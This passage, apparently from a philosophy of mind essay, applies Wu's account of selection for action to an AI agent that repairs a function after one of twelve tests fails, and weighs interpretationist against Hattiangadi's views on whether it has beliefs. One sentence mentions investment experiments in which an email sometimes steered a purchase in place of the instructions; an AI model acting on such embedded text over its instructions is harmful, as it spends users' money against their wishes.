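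The agent's behavior clearly has the structure of Wu's selection for action. The record may contain thousands of details, and the model could write many different commands. Given the request, the report about the empty list guides the next edit, and the 11 passing tests do not. The system can also select the wrong input, as in the investment experiments, where an email sometimes guided a purchase that the instructions should have guided. But Wu's inputs are the mental states of a subject. An interpretationist may say that the system believes the twelfth test failed, whereas Hattiangadi would say that it only produces text as if it believed this. The agent's repair of the function is compatible with both views.
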